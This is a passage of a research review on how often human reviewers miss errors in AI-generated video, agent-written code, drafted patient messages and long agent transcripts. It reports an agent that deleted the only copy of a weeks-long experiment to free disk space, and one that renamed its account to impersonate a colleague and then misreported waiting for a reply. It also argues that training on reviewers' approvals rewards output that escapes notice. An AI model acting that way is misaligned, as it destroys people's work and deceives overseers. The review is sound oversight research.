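The ranking fits the prediction that people mostly miss errors that leave the gist intact. A vanishing cup may not change the gist of a clip, but a clip that doesn't follow its prompt has the wrong gist. The ranking may also reflect what annotators could check, since they had a written prompt to compare with the clip but no written description of how the cup looked two seconds earlier.

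The low figure for appearances and disappearances is somewhat surprising. A sudden disappearance in the middle of a shot produces a transient, so change blindness predicts that people will miss disappearances mainly when a cut or another object hides the moment, or when the object fades slowly. Chinchure and colleagues do not separate these cases, so their figures cannot show whether annotators also missed sudden, visible changes.

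### Unreported errors that people may have seen

The timing rule makes short errors harder to match. Any segment an annotator marks will fall inside an error that lasts the whole clip, but for a one-second error, the segment must be in the right place and no longer than about 1.4 seconds. Prompt errors lasted longest on average, and appearance and disappearance errors were among the shorter ones, so some of the gap between them may come from the scoring. Chinchure and colleagues give results by type only for the strict rule, so we can't tell how much.

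Timing explains little across all errors, because almost two thirds of the errors in the key had no new report with a matching explanation at any time.

Annotators may also have tired of writing. Chinchure and colleagues suggest that nobody would write down a large number of errors, because the work is tedious, and that different people notice different things. The counts in the key are some evidence that people stopped early. Of the 600 clips, 484 had three or more errors, but the total was only 1,604 errors, so at least 332 clips must have had exactly three. Annotators had to report at least three errors per clip to qualify for the second round, so some may have stopped there with more to report.

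People also differ in what they think is worth reporting. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), a study of whether generated videos keep track of changes in a scene, examined clips on which annotators disagreed. It notes that one annotator may dismiss a subtle continuity glitch as irrelevant when another counts it as a failure. The two may have the same sensitivity to errors but different criteria for reporting them.

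These problems would all make the true miss rate lower than the figures suggest. But the answer key is also incomplete, and errors missing from it can't be counted as misses. The new annotators had met the same three-error minimum. If they again marked three errors, and these were about a third of those present, a typical clip had about nine errors, compared with 2.7 in the key. The true number would be lower if some of their reports were wrong or the language model failed to match two descriptions of the same error, and higher if some errors were so hard to see that everyone missed them.

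Counting missed errors requires a list of the errors in a video, and a slower inspection would produce a better list. In *Verus-Insight*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had annotators go through generated videos frame by frame to mark brief and subtle errors. They used the results to test AI models, and did not measure how many of the same errors people miss at normal speed.

### Telling real clips from generated ones

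Asking for a yes-or-no answer on every clip avoids the problem of tired writers and, if some of the clips are real, lets researchers measure false alarms. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) showed 16 untrained viewers clips of 4 to 8 seconds and asked whether each looked physically realistic. Half the clips were real. The other half were generated, and the researchers had already checked that they contained clear physical glitches.

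The viewers made more than 12,000 judgements. *Physion-Eval* summarises them with a measure called Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

J = H − F

J is 0 for a person who guesses and 100% for one who makes no mistakes. Depending on the generator, J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% for third-person scenes and from 48.4% to 61.8% for first-person scenes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained viewers reliably detect physical glitches, but their results imply high miss rates. The miss rate is 1 − J − F, where F is the share of real clips that viewers wrongly flagged and J is the share of faulty clips they caught minus F. If viewers wrongly flagged 10% of real clips, they missed between 53% and 65% of faulty third-person clips and between 28% and 42% of faulty first-person clips. The instructions probably added to the misses, because viewers had to call a clip realistic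 unless they saw a clear glitch.

The better results for first-person clips seem to conflict with the low match rate for disappearances, because experts found that objects failing to persist was one of the two most common kinds of glitch in first-person scenes. Viewers possibly did better because first-person videos had more glitches on average (1.56 compared with 1.28), and they had to notice only one to answer correctly. The experiment did not ask untrained viewers which glitch they had seen.

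In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (February 2026), Shi, Jiang and colleagues at the University of Cambridge reported a similar test with an eye tracker. They recruited 40 adults and prepared 80 five-second clips, half of them real and half made by Veo 3.1. Half the clips showed physics demonstrations, and the rest were based on professional stock footage of subjects such as wildlife and food. Each person judged 20 clips, and nobody saw both the real and the generated version of a scene.

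People were right 66.4% of the time. They mistook about 36% of the generated clips for real ones and about 31% of the real clips for generated ones. That gives a sensitivity, d', of about 0.85 and a criterion, c, of about 0.07, so they had almost no bias towards either answer. J was about 33%, within the range that *Physion-Eval* found for scenes shown from a third-person view.

Mistaking a generated clip for a real one is slightly different from missing an error. When people were asked afterwards how they had decided, 25 said they had looked for things that broke the laws of physics or otherwise made no sense. The other 15 relied on a general impression, such as textures looking artificial or everything looking too perfect. These 15 could answer correctly without finding an error. Others may have seen something odd and decided it could happen in real life.

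### Where people look

Before the judging task, Shi and colleagues had the same people watch 20 other clips and describe each in one sentence. With generated clips, people's eyes made longer jumps and rested for less time in each place when they were judging whether a clip was real than when they were describing one.

In one generated clip, a burning stick burst a balloon while a stick on a rotating stand turned into two sticks. People asked only to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon burst and then looked at the remains on the table. People judging whether the clip was real spread their attention more widely and looked more at the stand.

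This fits the prediction that following the story lowers detection, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a single clip, and the researchers did not ask the people describing it whether they had noticed the extra stick. Everyone also did the describing task first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change in how they watched.

In another generated clip, an orange ball rolled quickly across the scene while a tennis ball gradually turned from green to brown. Viewers who thought the clip was real had looked more at other parts of the scene than those who recognised it as generated. Shi and colleagues conclude that these viewers missed the change because they were looking elsewhere. Noticing the change could also have affected where people looked, since someone who sees something odd about a tennis ball is likely to keep looking at it.

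Neither clip tests the prediction that people miss errors even while looking at them, as some radiologists missed the gorilla. To measure how often this happens with generated video, researchers would need to count the people who looked at the tennis ball but did not notice its colour change.

### Watching a clip twice

*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether people look at different things when they see a clip again. Forty adults each watched 20 five-second clips of physics demonstrations, half of them made by Veo 3.1. Every clip played twice, and people waited until after the second viewing to judge whether it was real. They were right 78.4% of the time.

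The researchers compared people's gaze with the predictions of a computer model of which parts of a video will attract the eye. For generated clips, the correlation was 0.60 on the first viewing and 0.55 on the second. In one generated clip, a glass dispenser poured juice but the liquid level did not change. People watched the stream on the first viewing and paid more attention to the liquid level on the second.

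Shi and colleagues suggest that viewers first follow whatever stands out and then search for anomalies. The evidence supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. The measurements show that people's gaze moved away from the obvious places on the second viewing, but the correlation fell slightly more for real clips, from 0.59 to 0.53, and real clips contain no generation errors. The paper gives the juice dispenser as an example of gaze moving towards an error. People might also look around more because they already know what the main event is.

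In the February study, people saw each physics clip once and were right 70.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% after a second viewing in October. We can't attribute the difference of nearly 8 points to the second viewing, because the studies differed in other ways. They used different people and different clips, and the researchers wrote the prompts and chose the starting images somewhat differently. In February, people had also done the describing task before they began judging, and physics clips were mixed with stock footage, whereas in October they judged physics clips from the start.

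Chance may also explain much of the difference. Given the spread of scores in the February study, its 70.8% is uncertain by 7 or 8 points in either direction. Participants in the October study gave no judgement after the first viewing, so their final score can't be compared with an earlier one. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the same clips once or twice. Even then, any benefit from the second viewing could come from having twice as much time to watch rather than from starting again at the beginning.

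The two studies also disagree about whether people look at real and generated clips differently. In February, Shi and colleagues found almost no difference. People's pupils were wider when judging generated clips, but the clips may have differed in brightness, which also affects pupil size. The October study found that people's eyes made shorter jumps on generated clips and were more likely to return to the same places on the second viewing.

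The extra viewing cannot fully explain this disagreement, because some of the differences appeared during the first viewing. The stock footage in the February study may have made the clips so varied that a small effect was hard to detect. The studies agree more about people's judgements, since both found that viewers explored more when they thought a clip was real.

A manager probably couldn't use an eye tracker to find out whether a particular reviewer had noticed the errors. In the second part of the October study, 50 other people watched clips from five more generators. A statistical model used their gaze to predict whether viewers, on average, would rate a clip as realistic. With data from one viewer, the model was right 56% of the time, barely better than the 55% it would get by always giving the more common answer. With data from eight viewers, it was right 72% of the time.

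### What counts as an error, and whether annotators agree

Researchers classify video errors in different ways. *BrokenVideos* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has a category called attribute shift, for details that change from frame to frame, such as the colour of someone's clothes. *GenVideoLens* (2026) has 15 categories, and its annotators judge each one separately, because a clip can have consistent lighting but impossible reflections. *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 types of error, including a lack of coherence between shots. Most of these systems include continuity errors, but they use different names for them and group them with different errors, so the rates cannot simply be pooled.

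Annotators can agree quite well when they know what to examine. For *MotionInsight*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each of 6,879 real and generated videos. They told the annotators which moving object to watch and asked how well it kept its identity and shape, how smoothly it moved and how physically plausible its motion was. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

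| What annotators rated | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Whether the object stayed the same | 0.80 |
| Whether it moved smoothly | 0.68 |
| Whether its motion was physically plausible | 0.74 |

Annotators agreed most about whether the object stayed the same, the question closest to continuity. They agreed less about what had gone wrong. Each could choose one or more of 12 causes, and the overlap between two annotators' choices averaged 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical).

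A difference in the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 12.1% match rate for appearances and disappearances. Zhan and colleagues named the object, while Chinchure and colleagues' annotators had to watch the whole scene and decide for themselves what to report. The contrast fits the prediction that people find more when they search for a named discrepancy. The support is only indirect, because three people can also agree that an object stayed the same if all three missed the change.

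Tang and colleagues gave experts even more help. Four experts watched generated videos and chose the errors they saw from a list of six, some of which were not in the video. In one benchmark video, two footballs become one and then two again. The experts' answers were 80.3% correct overall, with 82.9% correct on the easiest videos and 77.4% on the hardest.

The list probably helped in the same way as the words that named the changing object in the flicker experiments. But it can't explain the whole difference between 80.3% and 26.8%. *Artifact-Bench* used experts and different videos, and it kept only videos on which several annotators could agree on an answer. An error that half the annotators overlooked was therefore less likely to end up in the test.

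### Videos that last for minutes

No known study measures how many errors people miss in generated clips lasting several minutes. Researchers have recently begun to test generators on videos with several shots, which contain continuity errors much like those in Levin and Simons's film of a conversation. *MSBench* (2026) shows one video in which two women's clothes change abruptly at a cut, and another in which a theatre's chairs and decorations change between two shots of the same scene.

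Inconsistencies between shots appear to be common in AI-generated video. In *PersonaShot* (2026), video generators scored 25.6% to 50.0% lower on consistency between shots than on the quality of individual shots. These scores measure different things, so the gap is not an error rate, but it suggests that a reviewer who judges each shot separately will overestimate the quality of the whole video.

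These benchmarks measure how well generators perform, not how much viewers notice. In *CaT-Movie* (2026), an AI model checks whether a character, object or scene still looks the same when it reappears. To validate the model's answers, two people labelled videos and a reviewer settled their disagreements by rechecking the frames, which left 557 items. Each item paired a video with a specific question, so the labels cannot show how often someone simply watching the story would notice that a coat had changed.

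The 600 clips that Chinchure and colleagues studied last about 65 minutes and contain 1,604 known errors, or about 25 per minute. If a longer video had errors at the same rate, a reviewer who caught 90% of them would still miss two or three per minute. A reviewer who reported 34.4%, as the new annotators did, would leave out about 16 per minute.

The number for a current generator may be lower, since the clips date from 2025 and many of their prompts were chosen to be difficult. But newer systems still make mistakes. On a set of difficult prompts, Zhan and colleagues' annotators gave Seedance 2.0 an average of 3.8 out of 5 for keeping objects the same, compared with 4.7 for real videos.

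The clips are also too short to test the prediction that people miss more errors when the two views are far apart in time, because views in a 6.5-second clip are at most a few seconds apart.

Slow drift is untested for a similar reason. The tennis ball changed colour gradually, but nobody made a version for comparison in which it changed at once. Shi and colleagues asked people how confident they were of recognising generated videos, but only once, at the end of the February session. Those answers cannot show whether people felt more confident about the clips they judged correctly than about the ones they misjudged.

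## How many errors do people miss in the work of AI agents?

In the most direct experiment so far, by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers failed to fix 61% of the silent defects in code that an AI agent had written for them. A silent defect is an error in finished work that produces no failed test, warning or other visible sign. The researchers recorded participants' checking in enough detail to show where most of it failed.

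A reviewer can miss an error by not looking at it, by looking at it without registering it, or by registering it but misjudging it. The radiologists whose eyes landed on the gorilla missed it in the second way. Not looking resembles the flicker experiments if the error is on the screen while the reviewer attends to something else, but it has little to do with perception if the reviewer never opens the file. Misjudging comes from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, which neither change blindness nor inattentional blindness explains.

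### Silent defects in code

The 36 participants wrote six short Python programs with a coding agent. For each program, they read a brief and asked the agent to write the code. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. The code had to pass automated checks before they could submit it. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

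The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In each round of three tasks, one program was correct, one failed the checks and came with a comment pointing out the problem, and one passed the checks but had a silent defect. After the first round, participants saw how well their programs had done and then did three new tasks.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that have a recorded outcome. Results varied so much between tasks that a different set of six defects could easily have given a different average.

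| Program | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Keeps the first report on a machine, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
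| Class tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again after merging them | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

All six defects leave the gist of the program intact, because the code gives sensible answers for ordinary cases. In the class schedule, the agent wrote "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. But we can't tell from this experiment whether people miss such errors more often than errors that change the gist, because the programs that failed visibly, mostly by returning nothing useful, changed the gist but also came with a warning.

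The tags program is the closest of the six to a continuity error, because its last step undoes what an earlier step did. Half the participants fixed it, which is better than average. But both steps were in one short function, so this result is only weak evidence of how well people catch contradictions that are far apart.

Programming skill seems to have mattered, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experts in the inattentional blindness experiments had a smaller and less certain advantage, which may mean that many of the programmers' misses came from not knowing what could go wrong.

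Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants "fixed" code that was already correct. Without this false-alarm rate, their results don't show whether people missed errors because they could not tell good code from bad or because they suspected a problem and let it go.

### Where the checking broke down

The billing program adds up each member's charges. If a member pays $50 and then gets a $50 refund, the total should be zero, but the defective code reports $50. Rerunning the example supplied with the brief would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a cancelled charge would not expose it either, because the code handles cancellations correctly. To fix the error, a participant had to spot it by reading the code, or think to test a refund and notice that the total was wrong.

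Dissanayake and colleagues traced every silent-defect task through these steps. The table shows how far participants got in the 43 cases they did not resolve.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
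| Got a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of these cases, the participant never produced a result that would have revealed the defect. One participant ran the supplied tests and, when they passed, assumed the code was right. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. These participants did some checking, but they relied on the tests or the agent instead of working out for themselves what needed checking.

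The 34 misses may not all have been failures to look. The faulty code was available in the editor the whole time, and some participants may have read the line that ignored refunds without noticing the error. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, which could in principle have shown who looked at that line, but the published analysis covers only general patterns of eye movement over each task. The experiment therefore does not test the prediction that reviewers miss errors outside their assigned checks even while looking at them.

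The five participants who got a revealing result and did not recognise it come closest to looking without registering. But some of them may have read the $50 and thought it was correct, which is a misjudgement, and the published counts do not separate them from any who glanced past it. The four who recognised the defect but did not fix it did not miss it, and leaving them out lowers the miss rate from 61% to 55%.

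Participants resolved 26 of the 40 defects (65%) when they tested a risk connected with the task's requirements, and 2 of the other 31 (6%). This fits the prediction that people find more when they search for a named discrepancy. But participants chose their own checks, and better programmers probably chose better checks and also understood the code better. Assigning the checks at random would give a fairer estimate of their effect.

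### Confidence and time

People who missed a silent defect usually felt sure of their work. In 79% of the unresolved cases, participants rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). This supports the prediction that confidence differs little between errors people catch and errors they miss.

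Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Finding a defect may also make a person feel thorough.

Time spent was the clearest difference between tasks where participants resolved the defect (10.8 minutes on average) and tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time is a result of detection rather than a cause, because anyone who finds a defect then has to spend time fixing it. A quick review therefore doesn't necessarily need a second check. The slower tasks also didn't have better results. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class schedule, which only one person got right, and 6.1 minutes on billing.

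### Does finding out about one error help people catch the next?

Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They saw their results between rounds, and one said that failing a task after feeling good about it suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The second round was therefore closer to a deliberate search for errors. Practice with the interface could also have helped. Unlike the people who watched a film twice, participants had new material in the second round, so familiarity with it could not have helped.

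Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, since more than 90% had already done so in the first. Cases in which they never found revealing evidence fell from 20 to 14, and cases in which they had it but did not recognise it fell from four to one. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants chose better checks and interpreted the results better. The rise in relevant checks could be due to chance, though the rise in recognised defects is too large for that.

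A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a program that had failed the checks, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct program came in between. Only six people did the tasks in that order.

The warning wearing off cannot fully explain the drop, because detection should then have returned to the 39% seen before the warning instead of falling far below it. One correct program may have made people trust the agent more than before, or chance may explain part of the result. Across all orders, participants resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the round.

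### Physicians who check drafted messages

Physicians reviewing AI-written messages missed errors at a similar rate. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians checked and edited 18 drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained seeded errors, which researchers plant to measure how many reviewers catch. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

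In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of about two thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician caught all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Some of these physicians must have looked at the drafts in which they left errors. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 65% left each error in place, so at least 20% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. Those who sent a draft unchanged may have read it closely, skimmed it or not read it.

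The errors probably got through for different reasons. A misspelled drug name is easy to read past, much as people read past Moses in the question about the ark. The physicians surely knew about ketoacidosis, but stomach bugs are common in children, and some may have considered the draft's explanation and accepted it, which would be misjudgment. The results do not show how many misses were of each kind.

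The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts were dangerous because of what they left out. An omission, like the vanished necklace, leaves nothing odd to see, yet the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports these results. The physicians may have caught omissions at a similar rate partly because they could compare the draft with the patient's message, which described the symptoms. With only four errors and 20 physicians, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

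AI models that review clinical notes do detect omissions less reliably than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues had models rate notes containing one error and correct versions of the same notes. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models rated the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the review setup. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers call the contrast with physicians indicative only, because the tasks and texts were different.

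### What developers read and what they skip

The programmers and physicians in these experiments had short pieces of work to check and little else to do. Developers who use agents in their jobs have to decide how much to read. Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show which errors a reviewer would never see, though the study did not measure missed errors.

Many of the developers relied on the agent's plan as a guide to what the agent then did. They had often put a lot of effort into agreeing on the plan with the agent. One developer reported looking at the plan and the final result and not caring what happened in between. A developer who reads only the plan will miss any step that departs from it. In the invoice example, the plan would include the promise to keep the originals but not the step that deleted them.

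They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought that, with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This is risky, since all the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the checks. Several of the interviewed developers recognised that this approach depends on the quality of the tests.

Skimming catches some errors better than others. One developer looked over the names and inputs of all the functions to see whether each was needed, and another checked that the agent had not left out any important files. Someone reading this way would probably notice an unnecessary function but miss a wrong comparison inside a necessary one. People in the flicker experiments likewise found changes to the main parts of a scene sooner than changes to minor details.

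Reading all of an agent's output does not always help overseers catch errors. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Any error would have been in full view, but the developer had little basis for recognising it, so missing it would be a misjudgment rather than a perceptual failure.

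The developers made review easier by giving agents small tasks, each of which produced a short log and a small amount of code. This partly explains why the developers rarely felt a need to watch the agents work. But reviewers who check small pieces separately can miss conflicts between them. One developer described agents that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it, and hours later made a different decision in another part. Each part may look fine when reviewed alone, just as each shot in a video with a continuity error may look fine by itself.

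Asking the agent to correct a mistake can cause more such conflicts. Two of the developers said they had to review the code again after every correction because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. Someone who checks only the requested correction could miss them.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so developers may have changed what they read.

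### Does the design of agents push people out of review?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that developers' shortcuts are a predictable result of how companies build agents. A person using an agent wants to finish a task but is also supposed to supervise the agent, judging each request for approval as an expert would. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them, and spread them across several places that may change or disappear, so people approve requests without paying close attention.

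In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: people who hand over routine work to a machine lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. If the same is true of AI agents, people get worse at supervising them the longer they do it.

Training could make this worse if companies use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. Tired reviewers tend to approve work that has a confident summary and is easy to skim, so training on their approvals would reward agents for producing such work. The remaining errors would increasingly be ones that reviewers do not notice. Experiments with seeded errors might then underestimate how many errors people miss in practice, because seeded errors have not been selected for getting past reviewers.

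This position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. The developer interviews are consistent with its argument about approval and volume, but they are not wholly independent, since Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. The evidence on fading skills is weaker. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of agents did no worse at resolving silent defects. But the experiment is a poor test of whether skills fade, because it compared different people at one time, and 36 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect.

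One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The position paper replies that a search engine only returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Participants improved between Dissanayake and colleagues' two rounds, which suggests that people can adapt quickly, but they had just learned which of their programs were wrong. In ordinary work, a silent defect may never be discovered, leaving the reviewer no reason to change.

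The position paper argues that better explanations and logs are only part of the solution, because explanations can be wrong and help only if people read them. Others might object that agents will become reliable enough not to need supervision. The paper responds that perfect reliability is still an assumption, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce it if those people approve work they have not examined.

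### Transcripts of hundreds of steps

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants checked single functions and the physicians checked short messages, so none of these results comes from people reading a long transcript. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but consequential errors in logs from a web-browsing agent.

The largest set of human judgements on longer runs measures how well annotators agreed, not how many mistakes they missed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently look for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. The runs averaged 28 steps for software repair, 33 for tasks in a computer terminal and 10 for scientific analysis, and the longest had 200. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement read the same way as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 for whether a run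 contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one.

That is fairly good agreement, and it shows that people can do this work when their only task is to find the first mistake. As with the video annotators, the agreement does not show how many mistakes the annotators missed. The researchers also discarded the few runs on which a third annotator could not settle a disagreement, and those may have been among the hardest.

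*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports lower agreement for a harder task, in which annotators had to mark every faulty step in long agent runs. Agreement among three of them was 0.54 on a similar scale, even though they had practised and had to give evidence for each error. A step counted as an error only if all three marked it. This rule excludes doubtful cases, but also many real errors that are easy to miss. If each annotator had a 70% chance of marking a real error, and their misses were independent, all three would mark it only 34% of the time.

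Rahman and colleagues describe a run that shows what a reviewer can miss by looking only at the outcome. An agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, losing weeks of computing. The agent then finished the project, and the run counted as solved. Each step seemed reasonable by itself, and someone reading through them would see an obstacle that the agent had overcome.

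An agent can make an error long before its effect is visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log had already contradicted the error. An AI model annotated the runs, so these figures describe the errors and evidence a human reviewer would have to connect, but they don't measure how many errors people miss.

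In another run from the same paper, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person who opened the log near the end would see an agent waiting for an answer. To find out why none came, they would have to go back past dozens of nearly identical entries to where the agent renamed its account.

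Nobody has measured how often people make such connections in transcripts of hundreds of steps. The predictions that misses increase with distance and that people miss slow drift more than abrupt change are therefore untested on agents. Rahman and colleagues say that people cannot locate failures at scale in runs that long, but they tested only AI models. The best of the six models found the first mistake in less than a third of the software and terminal runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, on the grounds that nobody, "human or model", reads something that long in one pass.

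## What else makes reviewers miss errors?

People who check AI output often work for a long time, come across few errors and trust the AI. Any of these conditions could make them miss an error, even one they could spot without remembering an earlier step.

### Long sessions

During the Second World War, British aircrews watching radar for German submarines missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the clock test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth used to study the problem. People watched a hand move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and tried to catch occasional double jumps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement.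 In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

Researchers have argued since 1963 about what changes during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they became worse at telling signals from non-signals. A third possibility, which is hard to tell apart from the other two, is that people stop attending for part of the time. If a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of sound items starts daydreaming for a quarter of the session, hits fall to 60% and false alarms to 7.5%. Calculated sensitivity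 (d') then drops from 2.12 to 1.69 and the calculated criterion (c) rises from 0.22 to 0.59, although the reviewer is as perceptive and as willing to report errors as before whenever they are paying attention.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that many reported losses of sensitivity may be artefacts of this kind, but that rejecting them all would go too far. According to the National Academies, true losses seem to occur only in very demanding tasks, such as those with fast events or a heavy load on memory. Following an agent's log as new lines appear may be such a task.

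Reading a finished transcript is less like the clock test. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments come and go, whereas people who screen medical images can study each image until they choose to move on. Someone who daydreams while reading a transcript can also reread the page, but only if they realise they were daydreaming.

### Rare errors

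In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the X-rays they read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. In the session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other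 eight, so all 15 were detectable.

The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, the six radiologists knew that the session was part of a study. But real patients should have made them more careful in the clinic, and a three-hour session should have tired them. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates imply that the criterion was higher in the clinic (about 0.16, compared with −0.28 in the session). Sensitivity looks lower in the clinic (about 1.37, compared with 1.79), but with only 50 cancers that difference could be due to chance too.

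Greater caution is reasonable when errors are rare. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

where p is the prevalence. Take a reviewer with a d' of 1.81, checking 10,000 items of which 100 contain an error. With a c of 0, this reviewer misses 18 errors and raises about 1,800 false alarms. The formula gives a c of 2.54, at which the reviewer raises about three false alarms but misses 95 of the 100 errors. If missing an error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0 again. A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore do badly at a job where misses are what matter.

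*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, and their sensitivity did not reliably change. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that journals have favoured striking results and that the true shift is smaller.

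The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite: when clear cases become rare, they start to count borderline ones too. But most of what a reviewer approves causes no visible trouble, so reviewers may still learn that errors are rare.

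People who expect to find nothing also stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. It is less clear that making people look longer would help. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing people to respond more slowly did not increase detection, though Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the criterion shift. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation for moving displays, so early quitting may matter less for video than for still images.

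A newer explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the computer asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the researchers' analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. Mind wandering could therefore explain why people miss more both when targets are rare and when sessions are long. However, people reported their own mind wandering, and they got no feedback on their searches, which is when the criterion shift is weakest. Caution may explain more of the misses when people do get feedback.

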